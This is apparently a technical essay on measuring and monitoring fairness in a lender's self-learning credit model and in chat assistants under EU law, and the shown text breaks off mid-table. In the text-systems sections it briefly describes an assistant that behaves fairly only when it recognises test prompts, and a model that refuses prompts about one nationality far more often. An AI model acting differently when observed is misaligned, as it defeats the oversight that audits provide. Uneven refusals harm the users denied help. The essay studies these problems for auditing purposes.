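The choice of measure should depend on what happens to people when the system is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three cases. If a screening test leads to a second look, the main harm is to people it misses, so equal false-negative rates may matter most. If a court uses a score to detain people, the harm falls on those who would not have offended, which suggests using equal false-positive rates. If a physician reads a clinical score and applies one threshold to everyone, the score has to be calibrated or it will mislead.

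In the lender's case, the harm is refusing people who would repay, which the equal opportunity metric measures directly. But the lender only learns whether the applicants it approves repay, so it uses the approval rate as a stand-in.

The stand-in, demographic parity, can reward decisions that the operator knows to be wrong, as Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*. The lender could close its 3-point gap by refusing another 240 good borrowers in group A, which would help nobody in group B. It could also approve group B's riskiest applicants, some of whom would end up with debts they can't repay. The lender should therefore report repayment rates among approved borrowers next to the approval gap, even though only the gap has a binding limit.

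### Why some measures conflict

A system generally cannot satisfy both calibration and equal error rates when its predictions are imperfect and the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who would repay.

Suppose the lender's model gives only two scores, and the lender approves everyone who scores 0.9 and refuses everyone who scores 0.4. The first two columns of figures below match the lender's actual approval rates, and the last shows a group B with fewer high scores. The table includes outcomes for refused applicants, which a real lender would not have.

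| | Group A | Group B | Group B with fewer high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.9: would repay / default | 4,320 / 480 | 1,026 / 114 | 720 / 80 |
| Score 0.4: would repay / default | 1,280 / 1,920 | 344 / 516 | 480 / 720 |
| Base rate | 70% | 68.5% | 60% |
| Good borrowers refused | 22.9% | 25.1% | 40% |
| Bad borrowers approved | 20% | 18.1% | 10% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in every column, so 90% of people with a score of 0.9 would repay, as would 40% of those with a score of 0.4. But the error rates differ, and they differ more when the base rates are further apart.

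The lender could try to even out the last column by approving some people with low scores. To refuse only 22.9% of good borrowers, as in group A, it would have to approve about 514 more people, of whom about 309 would default. The share of bad borrowers approved would then rise from 10% to 49%, compared with 20% in group A. The repayment rate among approved borrowers would fall from 90% to 70%.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this:

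FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FPR is the share of bad borrowers approved, FNR is the share of good borrowers refused, and PPV is the share of approved borrowers who repay. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores of any kind. A short version of the argument, close to one that Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) use in *The Pokémon Theorem*, needs only averages. Suppose good borrowers have the same average score, g, in both groups, and bad borrowers have the same average score, b. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate, so

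p(A) = p(A)g + (1 − p(A))b

p(B) = p(B)g + (1 − p(B))b

Subtracting the second line from the first gives p(A) − p(B) = (p(A) − p(B))(g − b). If the base rates differ, g − b must be 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every good borrower must score 1 and every bad borrower 0, which is perfect prediction.

A dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use, made this conflict famous in 2016. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova reports reoffending rates of 51% for black and 39% for white defendants in the data, so the error rates had to differ between the groups if the label was to be equally accurate for both.

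The conflict matters less when small differences are allowed. In the first two columns of the table, both error rates differ by only about 2 points, well inside a 5-point limit. Bell and colleagues searched five real datasets for selections that kept three measures within a small margin, and found them in 29 of the 32 combinations of outcome and group they tried. With a 5-point margin, such selections usually existed even when base rates were up to 10 points apart. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 datasets that also suggest the practical trade-offs are smaller than the theorems imply. However, Bell and colleagues used the true outcomes to pick people, so a model that has to predict those outcomes may not find the same fair selections.

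Adding more measures doesn't certify that a system is fair either. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that a system can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another one, as long as the groups' data differ. Their definition of a criterion is broad enough to include differences that few people would call unfair, but the result is still a good reason for the lender to choose its measures according to the harm at issue and not keep adding more.

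### How precisely the lender can know its gap

The lender knows exactly whom it approved last month, so the gap among those applicants was certainly 3 points. It is less sure how the model tends to treat the two groups, because another 10,000 applicants from the same population would have produced a slightly different gap. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[0.60 × 0.40 / 8,000 + 0.57 × 0.43 / 2,000] = 0.024

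or 2.4 points either way. Nearly all of it comes from group B, which has fewer applicants. The underlying gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 5.4 points, so one month at 3 points does not establish that the model meets the limit.

For a subgroup of 200 people a month with the same 57% approval rate, the margin of error on the gap with group A is 6.9 points, so even if the two approval rates were identical in a given month, the lender could not rule out a gap above 5 points.

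| Comparison with group A | One month | Three months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B (2,000 a month) | ±2.4 points | ±1.4 | ±0.7 |
| Subgroup (200 a month) | ±6.9 points | ±4.0 | ±2.0 |

Himmelreich and colleagues describe two ways to assign the burden of proof when the data are inconclusive. An optimist assumes the model is fair until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist assumes it is unfair until they show it is fair. With one month of the lender's data, the optimist would declare a breach only if the observed gap was above about 7.4 points, while the pessimist would pass the model only if the gap was below about 2.6 points. If the observed gap was 3 points, the optimist would pass the model and the pessimist would not.

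The lender could apply the optimist's rule each month, to avoid suspending updates because of random variation, and the pessimist's rule to the three-month figure. A steady 3-point gap would pass both. But any three-month gap above about 3.6 points would fail the pessimist's rule, so the lender would have to aim well below its official limit.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing fixed thresholds with a test of whether the gap differs from zero. The paper is right that a fixed threshold alone treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. But in large groups, a test against zero can flag gaps too small to matter. With a year of data, the lender would fail for a 1-point gap that it had already decided to tolerate. It is better to keep the tolerance and compare the gap's whole margin of error with it.

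Very small groups may have too little data to show any bias. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system refuses 90% of people overall, a subgroup in which everyone is refused needs at least 35 members before the disparity is statistically significant. When any count is below 30, they use a Bayesian method. It starts from a neutral assumption about the approval rates, updates it with the observed counts and simulates the range of gaps consistent with those counts. The resulting interval is more trustworthy but often very wide.

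Measuring error rates takes even more data because each rate uses only part of a group. In a simulation from *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing tool for clinical risk models, 8,000 patients per group gave a 73% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap in error rates. The median subgroup in its benchmark had 308 patients. The 8,000 figure is only a rough guide, since an approximate formula in the same work gives much more optimistic results.

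### What the lender can do about small groups

Extending the window to twelve months reduces the subgroup's margin to 2 points. But the lender retrains every month, so the average would cover twelve different models, and a subgroup disadvantaged in January might wait until the end of the year for a test result.

**Pooling** combines similar subgroups, or adjusts a small group's result towards that of a larger one. If the subgroup's approval rate is 47% and group B's is 57%, and the lender gives both figures equal weight, its estimate for the subgroup is 52%. The apparent gap with group A then shrinks from 13 points to 8. This is sensible if the 47% was mostly due to chance, but it hides part of the harm if the model does treat the subgroup differently.

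The lender can't produce more applicants, but it can use targeted sampling by running the subgroup's applications from the past year through the current model without acting on the results. That would give 2,400 cases in one day, all scored by the same model. However, the lender would have to store sensitive data for longer, last year's applicants may differ from this year's, and the replay can't show who would have repaid.

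If none of these works, the lender should record the subgroup as unresolved, which is safer than reporting a pass. Some newer metrics make the two hard to distinguish. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain, which helps prevent retraining a model to fix random noise. But if the subgroup of 200 had an observed gap of 6 points, it would score zero, the same as a large group with no gap.

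### Harm hidden inside a group

The lender can meet the limit for groups A and B and still seriously harm some of their members. Suppose the subgroup of 200 belongs to group B, and the lender approves 74 of its members (37%) and 1,066 of the other 1,800 (59%). Group B's total is still 1,140, or 57%, and the gap between groups A and B is still 3 points, but the gap between the subgroup and group A is 23 points.

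Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the extreme example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women, in a population divided equally by race and sex. It accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but no black women or white men. Such gaps can also arise by accident. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites evidence that common bias-correction methods often meet the limit for each attribute but still leave substantial gaps for combinations of attributes.

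Testing every combination of attributes isn't realistic. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 subgroups from just six attributes, which include ethnicity and nationality but not age. The lender's 10,000 monthly applicants would average fewer than four per subgroup. Running more tests also makes a false alarm more likely. If the lender ran independent tests on 20 subgroups, each with a 5% false alarm rate, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if no subgroup had a problem.

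Kearns and colleagues deal with small groups by multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population. This makes estimation manageable, but Himmelreich and colleagues object that it lowers the standard for minorities. The objection is decisive in the lender's case, because the subgroup makes up 2% of applicants and its weighted gap could never exceed 2 points. The lender could refuse every member of the subgroup and still meet a 5-point limit. A weighted limit also gives the operator a reason not to collect more data about a minority, since the limit becomes stricter as the group's share of the data grows.

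A more practical approach is to choose a short list of subgroups before looking at the results, based on known patterns of discrimination and on who is most exposed to harm. The lender can keep the 5-point limit for all of them but vary the time window, checking a subgroup of 200 for very large gaps every month and against the 5-point limit once a year. The law is of limited help in choosing the list. Meding notes that it is still an open question whether the EU's Court of Justice recognises intersectional discrimination as a distinct form.

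### Systems that produce text

Testers can check for bias in a chat assistant, which has no approval rate, by giving it pairs of prompts that differ only in the person's stated or implied group. They then compare the assistant's refusal rate, accuracy, tone and recommendations across groups.

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) shows why refusals need their own measure. Kashif and colleagues gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Two models never refused. The third, Llama 3.1, refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Many bias audits discard refusals before scoring, which would remove this difference from the results. The researchers included the refusals and ran seven automated bias detectors, but none identified the problem. Several made North Koreans look better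 treated, because a polite refusal contains no offensive words. One word list appeared to pick up the difference, but only because it included "can", which matched "I can't".

They recommend reporting refusal rates by group and, separately, bias in the remaining answers. Refusals can be easy to miscount. In a second set of prompts, their first search missed 20 refusals that used a curly apostrophe, which made the ratio between the groups appear to be 1.15 instead of 1.76.

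Equal refusal rates don't guarantee equal treatment. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 the same 30 requests for career advice from eight stated identities. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 used significantly more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", with younger men. Both models are now old, so the method is more useful than the result. It is also unclear how much harm a few extra hedges do. It would matter more if a loan assistant encouraged some groups to apply but not others.

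Matched pairs measure bias more precisely than the same number of unrelated prompts. Suppose testers run 2,000 pairs, the two recommendations differ in 5% of them, and those differences favor each group equally often. The margin of error for the gap between the groups' recommendation rates is then about 1 percentage point. With 2,000 unrelated prompts per group and a recommendation rate near 50%, it would be about 3 points. Testers can also write as many prompts as they like about small groups, while the lender has only the people who apply.

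Testing a thousand variations of one sentence reveals little about bias in other sentences. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) collected 300,000 responses in which six models chose between first names to fill a blank, and found that the bias depended heavily on the sentence. A requirement for text should therefore specify a varied set of tasks and a minimum number of pairs for each. The tasks should also resemble what users actually ask, or the assistant may pass the test on prompts that users don't send.

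### Objections to treating bias as a reliability problem

One objection is that a system can be reliably biased, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Deman recounts that the tax authorities introduced a self-learning system in 2013 to detect fraud and errors, and that it gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch citizenship. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Using nationality as a risk factor was a design choice, so the system would have been biased even if its behaviour had been stable.

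A steady 13-point gap would still breach the lender's limit every month. A limit on the difference in false accusations between citizens and non-citizens could have exposed the Dutch system early, if someone had independently checked the accusations. But a permanent gap of 4.9 points would pass the lender's limit, and group B would receive 98 fewer loans a month than under equal approval rates. The lender should therefore review the limit from time to time and ask whether it could reasonably achieve a smaller gap.

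A more serious objection is that a number can replace a moral or legal judgement. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Deman argues that a system could comply fully with the AI Act and still discriminate. EU law forbids treating even one person less favourably because of their ethnicity, even if approval rates are equal across groups. A neutral rule that puts a group at a disadvantage may be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate means. Depending on the cause, a 4-point gap in approval rates could therefore be illegal while a 6-point gap is legal.

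The data behind the number may also be unjust. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a study of hiring in which adjusting the data to equalise base rates seemed to produce parity on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

The best argument for a limit is that without one, nobody has to act when the gap grows, and the people harmed are unlikely to notice because each of them sees only one decision. Writing the six parts also forces the lender to make its moral choices openly, where others can challenge them. But staying within the limit doesn't prove that the lender treats people fairly. Meding warns that technical standards can create a false sense of safety, and an internal target can do the same. The lender should investigate complaints and suspicious cases even when the gap is well under 5 points, and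 leave the question of discrimination to people who can examine the reasons for a decision.

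## Gathering the data that monitoring needs

To check its 5-point limit, the lender needs to know whom it approved, which group each applicant belongs to and which version of the model made the decision. To calculate error rates, it also needs to know who would have repaid. The lender can easily record its own decisions, but applicants may not want to state their ethnicity, privacy law restricts the use of that information, and nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

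### What to log for each decision

| Record | What the lender can do with it |
|---|---|
| Input, including any stored notes that the system added | Run the same case through another model |
| Output: score, cut-off and decision | Compute approval rates and find cases near the cut-off |
| Model version and training data version | Trace a change in the gap to an update |
| Applicant's group, in a separate file with restricted access | Compute the gap |
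| Later outcome and its date | Check calibration and error rates |
| Human override, with the reason | Separate the model's decisions from the staff's |

Monitoring needs a record of overrides because staff decisions can also create a gap between groups. If the model's gap is 3 points and loan officers then reverse 60 approvals in group B, the final gap is 6 points. Without that record, the lender might retrain a model whose gap was within the limit.

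A self-learning system can be impossible to audit if its records don't show which model version made each decision. Suppose an update that widens the gap between groups from 3 points to 13 goes live halfway through a month. The gap for the month is about 8 points, which describes neither version. Release dates can't reliably identify the version, because services often run two versions side by side while they introduce a new one. Delayed outcomes make the problem worse. If a lender updates its model monthly and a borrower defaults after a year, the lender will have released about twelve newer versions and won't know which version approved the loan.

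A system that updates after every case would need a new version number each time, and storing every version in full could be expensive. Its operator can save a full copy at regular intervals and record each update in sequence, so that engineers can rebuild any version in between. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the AI Act, recommends a unique identifier for each dataset and each training run for the same purpose.

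The Act itself is less specific. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to support monitoring after release. This requirement will apply to the lender from the same date as Article 15. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so the lender has to decide for itself which fields to log. Firms that use a high-risk system must also keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A lender that kept them for only six months would delete the record of its decision on a one-year loan before learning whether the loan was fully repaid.

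### Asking, linking and inferring

A developer needs ethnicity data to check a model for bias even if the model doesn't use that data, because an address can reveal ethnicity (van Bekkum, 2024, working draft of *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*).

The most direct way to get such data is to ask, but few people may answer. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members, who volunteered it in a survey. The company tried to adjust statistically for who had chosen to respond. The adjusted results showed the correct direction of bias, but the size of the bias was hard to estimate accurately. In some cases, firms aren't allowed to ask. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) explains that US lenders must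 collect an applicant's race for mortgages but generally can't for other credit.

A lender can also link its files to records that already contain the information. Xin and colleagues did this for car insurance, using North Carolina's voter file, in which people state their own race. Linking avoids a new survey, but it leaves out anyone who is missing from the other file or whose details don't match. A voter file, for instance, excludes non-citizens, who may be among the applicants whose treatment a lender most needs to check.

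If neither works, the lender can infer group membership. The standard US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with where they live:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

Here r is the group, s the surname and g the area, and the sum runs over all groups. For example, if half the people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and half to group B, and the applicant's area is home to 0.1% of group A's members and 0.3% of group B's, the probability that the applicant belongs to group B is 0.5 × 0.003 / (0.5 × 0.003 + 0.5 × 0.001), or 75%. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within a group, an assumption that fails when relatives live near one another.

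BISG also needs a table of surnames by group, and few countries outside the United States have one. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the table with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. It combines the lists with data on where each group lives. The resulting probabilities were accurate in tests on US voter files, the 1900 US census and Lebanon's voter registry, so the method may eventually help lenders in Europe.

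### How wrong group labels distort the gap

An auditor who uses BISG often assigns each person to the likeliest group. Suppose the lender does this and labels 2,000 of its 10,000 applicants as group B. Of these, 600 really belong to group A, and another 600 members of group B have ended up with an A label. The labels are right for 88% of applicants, which sounds good. If the model approves 60% of group A and 47% of group B, the lender will measure:

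- label A: (7,400 × 60% + 600 × 47%) / 8,000 = 59.0%
- label B: (1,400 × 47% + 600 × 60%) / 2,000 = 50.9%

The gap appears to be 8.1 points, when it is really 13. Chasalow and colleagues give the general formula:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of A labels that are wrong − share of B labels that are wrong)

In the example, the multiplier is 1 − 0.075 − 0.30 = 0.625, so the lender could have a true gap of 7.9 points and still measure 4.9, just inside its limit.

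The calculation assumes that the lender approves mislabelled applicants at the same rate as the rest of their true group. This is often false, because where someone lives affects both their label and their chance of getting a loan. In the example, the lender's original approval rates were 60% for group A and 57% for group B. If the 600 mislabelled members of group A live in poorer areas, the lender might approve only 40% of them. If the 600 mislabelled members of group B live in richer areas, it might approve 65% of them. The lender would then measure approval rates of 61.9% for label A and 49.5% for label B, a gap of 12.4 points instead of the true 3.

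Errors in both directions occur in real data. Chen, Kallus and Mao (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, found that assigning people to single groups generally exaggerated the gap in a set of mortgage applications, and that the size of the error depended heavily on the probability threshold. Xin and colleagues found that using inferred race could shrink or enlarge estimated gaps in insurance prices. This makes it hard to interpret results from systems such as Meta's check on ad delivery, which assigns race at a 50% threshold, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025).

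The lender could instead count an applicant with a 75% chance of belonging to group B as three-quarters of a person in B and one-quarter in A. This uses more of the information than assigning each applicant to one group, but it tends to understate the gap. If two applicants share a surname and an area, the method divides both between the groups in the same proportions, even if one is in group A and got a loan and the other is in group B and didn't.

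The error can be very large. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) compares Democratic registration among black and white voters using North Carolina's voter file. The true gap was 54.6 points, but the most popular BISG-based method estimated it at 24.1. The paper's own method estimated 48.5 from the same probabilities. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area with the same recorded characteristics. That is reasonable for a lender whose model doesn't use names, but less so if loan officers see them.

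Whichever method it uses, the lender should ask a random sample of applicants for their group and compare the answers with the inferred labels. In the first example, this would reveal the multiplier of 0.625. Dividing the measured 8.1 points by 0.625 gives the true 13, provided the labeling errors are unrelated to approval, which the lender can check with the same sample.

### What Article 4a of the AI Act allows

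The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, generally prohibits firms from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, disability and sexual orientation. A firm could ask for explicit consent, but van Bekkum notes that it often cannot obtain legally valid consent. Sex and age are not special categories, so the lender can compare men and women without a special exception, though ordinary privacy rules still apply.

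Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally made an exception that let only providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amending regulation of the European Parliament and Council replaced it with Article 4a, which keeps the same exception for these providers and extends it to firms that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. These additional firms can use the exception if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. The article specifically mentions feedback loops, "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". It doesn't require the additional firms to look for bias.

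Every firm that relies on the exception has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The firm technically limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, with duties of confidentiality, and the firm documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
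- The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The Commission's draft set a looser test for high-risk providers, "necessary" instead of "strictly necessary". The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor recommended the stricter wording in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), and the final law adopted it.

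Article 4a is in a chapter of the Act that already applies, so the lender can rely on it before its Article 15 duties begin. Inferring ethnicity from names probably doesn't avoid the conditions, since the result is still information about someone's ethnicity. Linking files may also be difficult if it requires another organisation to see the data.

The deletion rule is hard to apply to a system that keeps learning. If the lender corrects a gap in March and deletes the records of each applicant's group, it can't check whether the April update has brought the gap back for the same applicants. The law doesn't define when a bias counts as "corrected" in a model that changes every month. A cautious lender would set a fixed retention period, justify it in writing, and keep only total counts by group and model version once the period ends.

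LinkedIn's system shows how far a firm can limit access to individual data. One team holds estimated probabilities of members' race and ethnicity, and another holds the scores of the AI system under test. Osoba and colleagues describe how the teams encrypt their files, match them on encrypted member identifiers and compute weighted totals while the scores remain encrypted. Only the totals for each group are decrypted. The system also randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers so that nobody can be certain how a particular member answered. It deletes the individual data after each measurement.

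The company found no statistically significant differences between groups in two ranking systems, but this is weaker evidence of fairness than it may seem. A system passes if the groups' margins of error overlap, which can happen because there is too little data. The weighting method tends to understate gaps, and the measurements left out residents of some US states because of local privacy laws.

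### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Suppose the lender waits twelve months before it decides whether a borrower has repaid as agreed. The outcome labels for January's loans are then complete the following January, long after the model that approved them has been replaced. Missed payments in the first three months would give an earlier signal, but it may be less reliable for one group than for the other. For example, if more people in group B have seasonal jobs, more of them may miss a payment in winter and catch up by summer.

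Waiting doesn't reveal whether refused applicants would have repaid. The lender can't measure equal opportunity from the outcomes it has, because every borrower known to have repaid was approved. The approval rate among known good borrowers is therefore 100% in both groups, and the measured gap is zero however badly the model treats group B. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), accuracy measured only on observed outcomes can likewise be overstated where it matters most.

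Lenders have traditionally estimated the missing outcomes from those of approved applicants, a method called "reject inference". *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes versions that reweight the approved cases or extrapolate from them. But a refused applicant may differ from an approved one with a similar file, especially if a loan officer noticed something that isn't in the file. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency trading, cites research by Crook and Banasik on consumer credit, which found that the assumption reject inference needs held only under narrow conditions.

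Approving a small random share of refused applicants is the most trustworthy way to learn how many would have repaid. The lender refuses 3,200 people in group A and 860 in group B each month. Approving a random 5% of them would add 160 loans in group A and 43 in group B, with each loan representing 20 refused applicants. If 40% of refused applicants in each group would repay, as in the earlier two-score example, a year of these loans would let the lender estimate, to within about 2 percentage points, how much the share of good borrowers it refuses differs between the groups.

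This is expensive, because about 122 of the 203 extra loans each month would default. It could also harm borrowers who take on debts they can't repay. The lender could reduce both the losses and the harm by making the loans small and choosing more applicants from just below the cut-off. It would have to log each applicant's chance of selection, since a selected applicant who had a 10% chance represents 10 people and one who had a 1% chance represents 100. The same records can later help correct the training data.

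**Differences between human decision-makers** provide similar information without deliberately risky loans. Suppose the lender randomly assigns borderline applications to two loan officers, who review 100 each. The strict officer approves 50 applicants, of whom 45 repay, and the lenient one approves 70, of whom 57 repay. The additional 20 loans brought 12 more repayments, so about 60% of the people whom only the lenient officer would approve are good borrowers. This works only if the lenient officer would also have approved everyone the strict one did. It provides no information about applicants whom both would refuse, and a lender that automates most decisions has few such comparisons.

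**Bounds** require no new loans. The lender works out the best and worst cases consistent with its records. In the two-score example, it knows of 1,026 good borrowers in group B, and anywhere from none to all of the 860 members it refused might also have repaid. The share of good borrowers it refused is therefore between 0 and 46% for group B, and between 0 and 43% for group A. These ranges are too wide to be useful.

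Assumptions narrow the range. If 30% to 50% of refused applicants in each group would repay, group B's share minus group A's is between −7 and +11 points. If refused applicants in both groups would also repay at the same rate, the difference is between 1.9 and 2.5 points. Nearly all of that precision comes from assuming that the model's refusals are equally accurate for both groups, which is close to what the lender wanted to find out. Bounds are still useful because they show how much of a conclusion comes from the data. For binding decisions, I would trust a small random sample more than a narrow bound.

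### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Suppose a hospital model flags patients who are likely to need readmission within 30 days, and 60% of them would return if nobody intervened. Clinicians trust the model and arrange early follow-up appointments for 90% of the flagged patients, which halves those patients' risk. Now only 33% of flagged patients return. The model looks much less accurate than before, although its predictions are just as good and patients are better off.

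This can also create a false difference between groups. If clinicians arrange follow-up for 90% of flagged patients in group A but only 50% in group B, 33% of flagged patients in group A and 45% in group B will return. The model appears more accurate for group B because those patients are getting less care. The hospital can discover this only if it logs what clinicians did after each prediction.

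Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, used a readmission model of this kind to compare ways of monitoring. They considered three questions a hospital might ask:

- Are the model's positive and negative predictions right often enough on average?
- Are they right often enough within each named subgroup?
- Is the model overconfident about the risk for any subgroup, given the treatment its patients received?

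For each question, they simulated one version with ordinary hospital records and another in which chance partly determined who got follow-up. The first two questions require a correction similar to the one for the lender's random loans. If only one in ten similar patients goes without follow-up, each patient without it counts as ten. But the more closely clinicians follow the model, the fewer untreated high-risk patients there are to learn from. The third question can be answered without these weights by comparing each patient's outcome with the risk the model predicted under the treatment that patient received.

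In the simulations, the model became less accurate partway through. A simple monitor that ignored treatment was the fastest to detect this when the change affected all patients, partly because follow-up had already made the model look worse, but it could be among the slowest in other cases. Among the corrected methods, checking for overconfidence consistently detected the problem most often. Assigning treatment at random helped only when the change affected patients who got follow-up, which was the less common choice in ordinary practice.

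Feng and colleagues therefore consider ordinary records and the overconfidence check reasonable for this hospital. The result depends on the records containing every important reason for a clinician's decision, which nobody can verify from the records alone. An alarm may also mean the model was badly calibrated from the start.

If a lender charges higher interest to applicants with low scores, some may default because of the higher payments, which will make the model look right about them. The lender should therefore log the interest rate and loan size with each decision. Otherwise, it may mistake the effect of its own terms for a difference between the groups. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies systems in which predictions affect outcomes and the operator sees outcomes only for the people it accepts.

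### Scheduled tests for systems that produce text

The operator of a chat assistant can create its own data by running a fixed set of matched prompts after every update and at regular intervals in between. Because the prompts stay the same, changes in the results can't come from changes in what users ask. The operator should repeat each prompt several times, since answers vary by chance, and save the full answers with the model version and any stored notes.

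Test conversations must stay out of the training data. Otherwise the assistant may learn to answer the test prompts well while its other answers remain biased. The operator can also keep a second set of prompts that it replaces regularly. Each time it replaces them, it should run the old and new prompts on the same model, so that it doesn't mistake a harder test for a worse model.

Even a good fixed set of test prompts differs from real traffic. Real users write in dialect, make spelling mistakes and return to earlier conversations, while test prompts are usually short and tidy. The mix of topics also matters. Suppose a test covers ten tasks equally and finds an 8-point gap in one, advice on whether to apply for a loan, and none in the others. The average gap is 0.8 points, but if 40% of real conversations are about that task, the average across real conversations is 3.2 points. Real traffic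 would show the mix, but the gap is hard to measure from it because the operator rarely knows which groups users belong to, and people in different groups may ask different questions. It makes sense to use real traffic to choose and weight the tasks, and matched prompts to measure the gap within each.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Hundreds of nearly identical requests that mention someone's ethnicity for no obvious reason don't look like ordinary use. If the assistant recognises 70% of the prompts and treats both groups alike in those, but has a 10-point gap in the rest, the test will show a gap of only 3 points. The operator can make recognition harder by basing prompts on anonymised real requests and spreading them through normal traffic. But the operator can't be sure this has worked, so a small gap in testing is weaker evidence than a small gap in use.

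Operators then have to score thousands of answers, and they often use another language model to do it, which may have its own biases. Suppose the assistant gives helpful answers to 80% of prompts from each group, but the grader wrongly rejects 5% of the helpful answers to group A and 12% of those to group B, and makes no other errors. The scores will be 76% and 70.4%, a gap of 5.6 points, even though the assistant is equally helpful to both groups. Errors in the other direction could hide a real gap, much as the automated detectors tested by Kashif and colleagues missed a large difference in refusals.

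Hiding the prompt's group from the grader helps, although the answer itself may reveal it. People should also score a random sample of answers from each group without seeing the grader's scores. The log should also include the grader's version, because updating the grader can shift the measured gap even if the assistant hasn't changed. Before comparing results across such an update, the operator should have the new grader score saved answers that the old one has already scored.

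## Detecting a breach as decisions arrive

The lender decides more than 300 applications a day, so it can check for a breach before the end of the month. Checking more often should shorten the detection delay, the time between the start of a breach and the alarm. It also makes it more likely that a gap that looks like a breach will appear by chance in at least one check.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

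A significance test has a 5% false alarm rate only if the lender runs it once, on an amount of data chosen beforehand. Suppose the true gap is exactly 5 points, which the requirement still allows, and the lender tests each week's decisions separately. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If the lender instead tests all the data collected so far each week, the chance is roughly 30%, because successive tests share most of their data. That chance keeps rising for as long as the tests continue.

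A simple correction divides the permitted 5% among the tests, with half going to the first week, a quarter to the second, and so on. The total then never exceeds 5%, but the tenth week gets only 0.005%. If each test uses one week of data, an uncorrected test would report a breach when the observed gap was above about 9 points. With the correction, the threshold would be about 15 points in week ten and nearly 19 in week twenty. Dividing the 5% equally among 52 weekly tests would lower the threshold to 13 points, but would leave the lender with none of the 5% for tests after the first year.

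An anytime-valid test avoids this problem because its false alarm rate stays within its set limit no matter how often the lender checks the data. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents such a test for fairness, based on a betting game.

### The betting test

Imagine a sceptic who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the lender favours group A by more than the tolerance. Each bet uses one decision from each group. It changes the sceptic's wealth W as follows:

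W(t) = W(t − 1) × [1 + λ(t) × (d(t) − ε)]

Here d is the decision on the applicant from group A minus the decision on the applicant from group B, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The tolerance ε is 0.05, and λ sets the size of the bet. A second sceptic makes the reverse bet, that the lender favours group B by more than 5 percentage points. The alarm sounds when either sceptic's wealth reaches 2/α, where α is the permitted false alarm rate, so the threshold is 40 when α = 0.05.

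Suppose an update cuts group B's approval rate to 45% while group A's stays at 60%, and λ is 0.2.

| Decisions in the pair | Share of pairs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
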